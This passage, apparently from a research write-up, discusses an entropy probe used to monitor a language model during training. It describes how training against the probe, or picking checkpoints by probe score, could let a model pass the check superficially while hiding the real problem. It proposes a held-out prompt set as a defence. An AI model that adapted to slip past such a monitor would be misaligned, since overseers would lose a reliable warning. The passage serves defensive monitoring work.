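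If the trainer replaced the prompts partway through training, the new results couldn't be compared directly with those from earlier rounds. A trainer who has saved checkpoints can fix this by running the new prompts on the old models too.

Training directly for high entropy on the probe would make it useless as a warning. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model for more varied answers by changing less than 0.1% of its parameters. Such a small change might restore fair coin flips without making any wrong answer easier to correct. Repeatedly choosing the checkpoint with the best probe scores has a similar but weaker effect. A trainer can guard against both by keeping a second set of prompts out of all training and checkpoint decisions and using it only for occasional checks. If answers stay varied on the regular prompts but narrow on the second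 set, the model has probably adapted to the regular prompts.
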